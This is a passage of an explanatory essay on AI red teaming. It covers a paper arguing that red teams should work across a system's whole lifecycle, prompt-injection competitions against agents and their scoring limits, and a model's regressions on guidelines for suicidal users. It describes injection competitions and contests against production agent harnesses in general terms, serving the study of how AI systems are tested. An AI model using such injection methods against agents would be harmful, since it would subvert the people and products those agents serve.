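Competitions mostly find flaws that judges can score quickly, such as a forbidden answer or a harmful action by an agent. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that this misses much of the harm AI systems cause. They trace red teaming to Prussian war games and describe its original purpose as challenging the assumptions behind a plan. They believe that red teaming in AI has narrowed to finding clever ways to make a finished model misbehave.

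Many harms arise from how people and organisations use a system, even if the model does what its developer intended. People may rely on it too much, or a company may use it for a decision that nobody should automate. Majumdar and colleagues therefore want red teams to start before anyone builds the system, by asking whether the problem needs AI and who might suffer if the project succeeds. The work would continue through design, data collection, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. The teams would include policy specialists and experts in the field where the system will be used, because technical testers often lack training in law, ethics or the cultures of the people affected.

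A developer that judged safety by injection competition scores could easily overlook other safety problems. Sonnet 5 tied for the best result in the June competition, but it had two regressions in how it followed guidelines for messages to suicidal users. No injection competition would have found these regressions, because they involve no attacker and no harmful use of a tool. Anthropic had another Claude model review a draft of the card's alignment section, and the review found that the draft left them out. Anthropic considered the subject outside that section's scope.

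Competition organisers defend the events on narrower grounds. CAISI argues that human competitors adapt as real attackers do, whereas a fixed set of old attacks can't. It also thinks that comparing models under the same attacks helps organisations choose between them, since a more capable model isn't always more secure. These are good reasons to hold competitions, but they don't address the complaint about harms that involve no attacker.

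The 2024 exercise on OLMo offers a partial answer. Its judges rewarded reports of gaps between the model's documentation and its behaviour, so the report about invented laws could win a prize even though it involved no attacker. But experts had to read the reports, while software did most of the judging in the much larger agent competitions.

Majumdar and colleagues also object that testers concentrate on models instead of the products people use. Organisers can fix this more easily. Dziemian and colleagues found lower success rates in the coding tasks, which already used records of real agent sessions, and they plan to base more scenarios on such records. In October 2026, Gray Swan announced a challenge with $300,000 in prizes, more than seven times the pool of the first injection competition. The Beam report describes what appears to be the same event as a three-week contest against *production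 agent harnesses*, the software that companies run around their models. The contest will test whole products, but still only for prompt injection.
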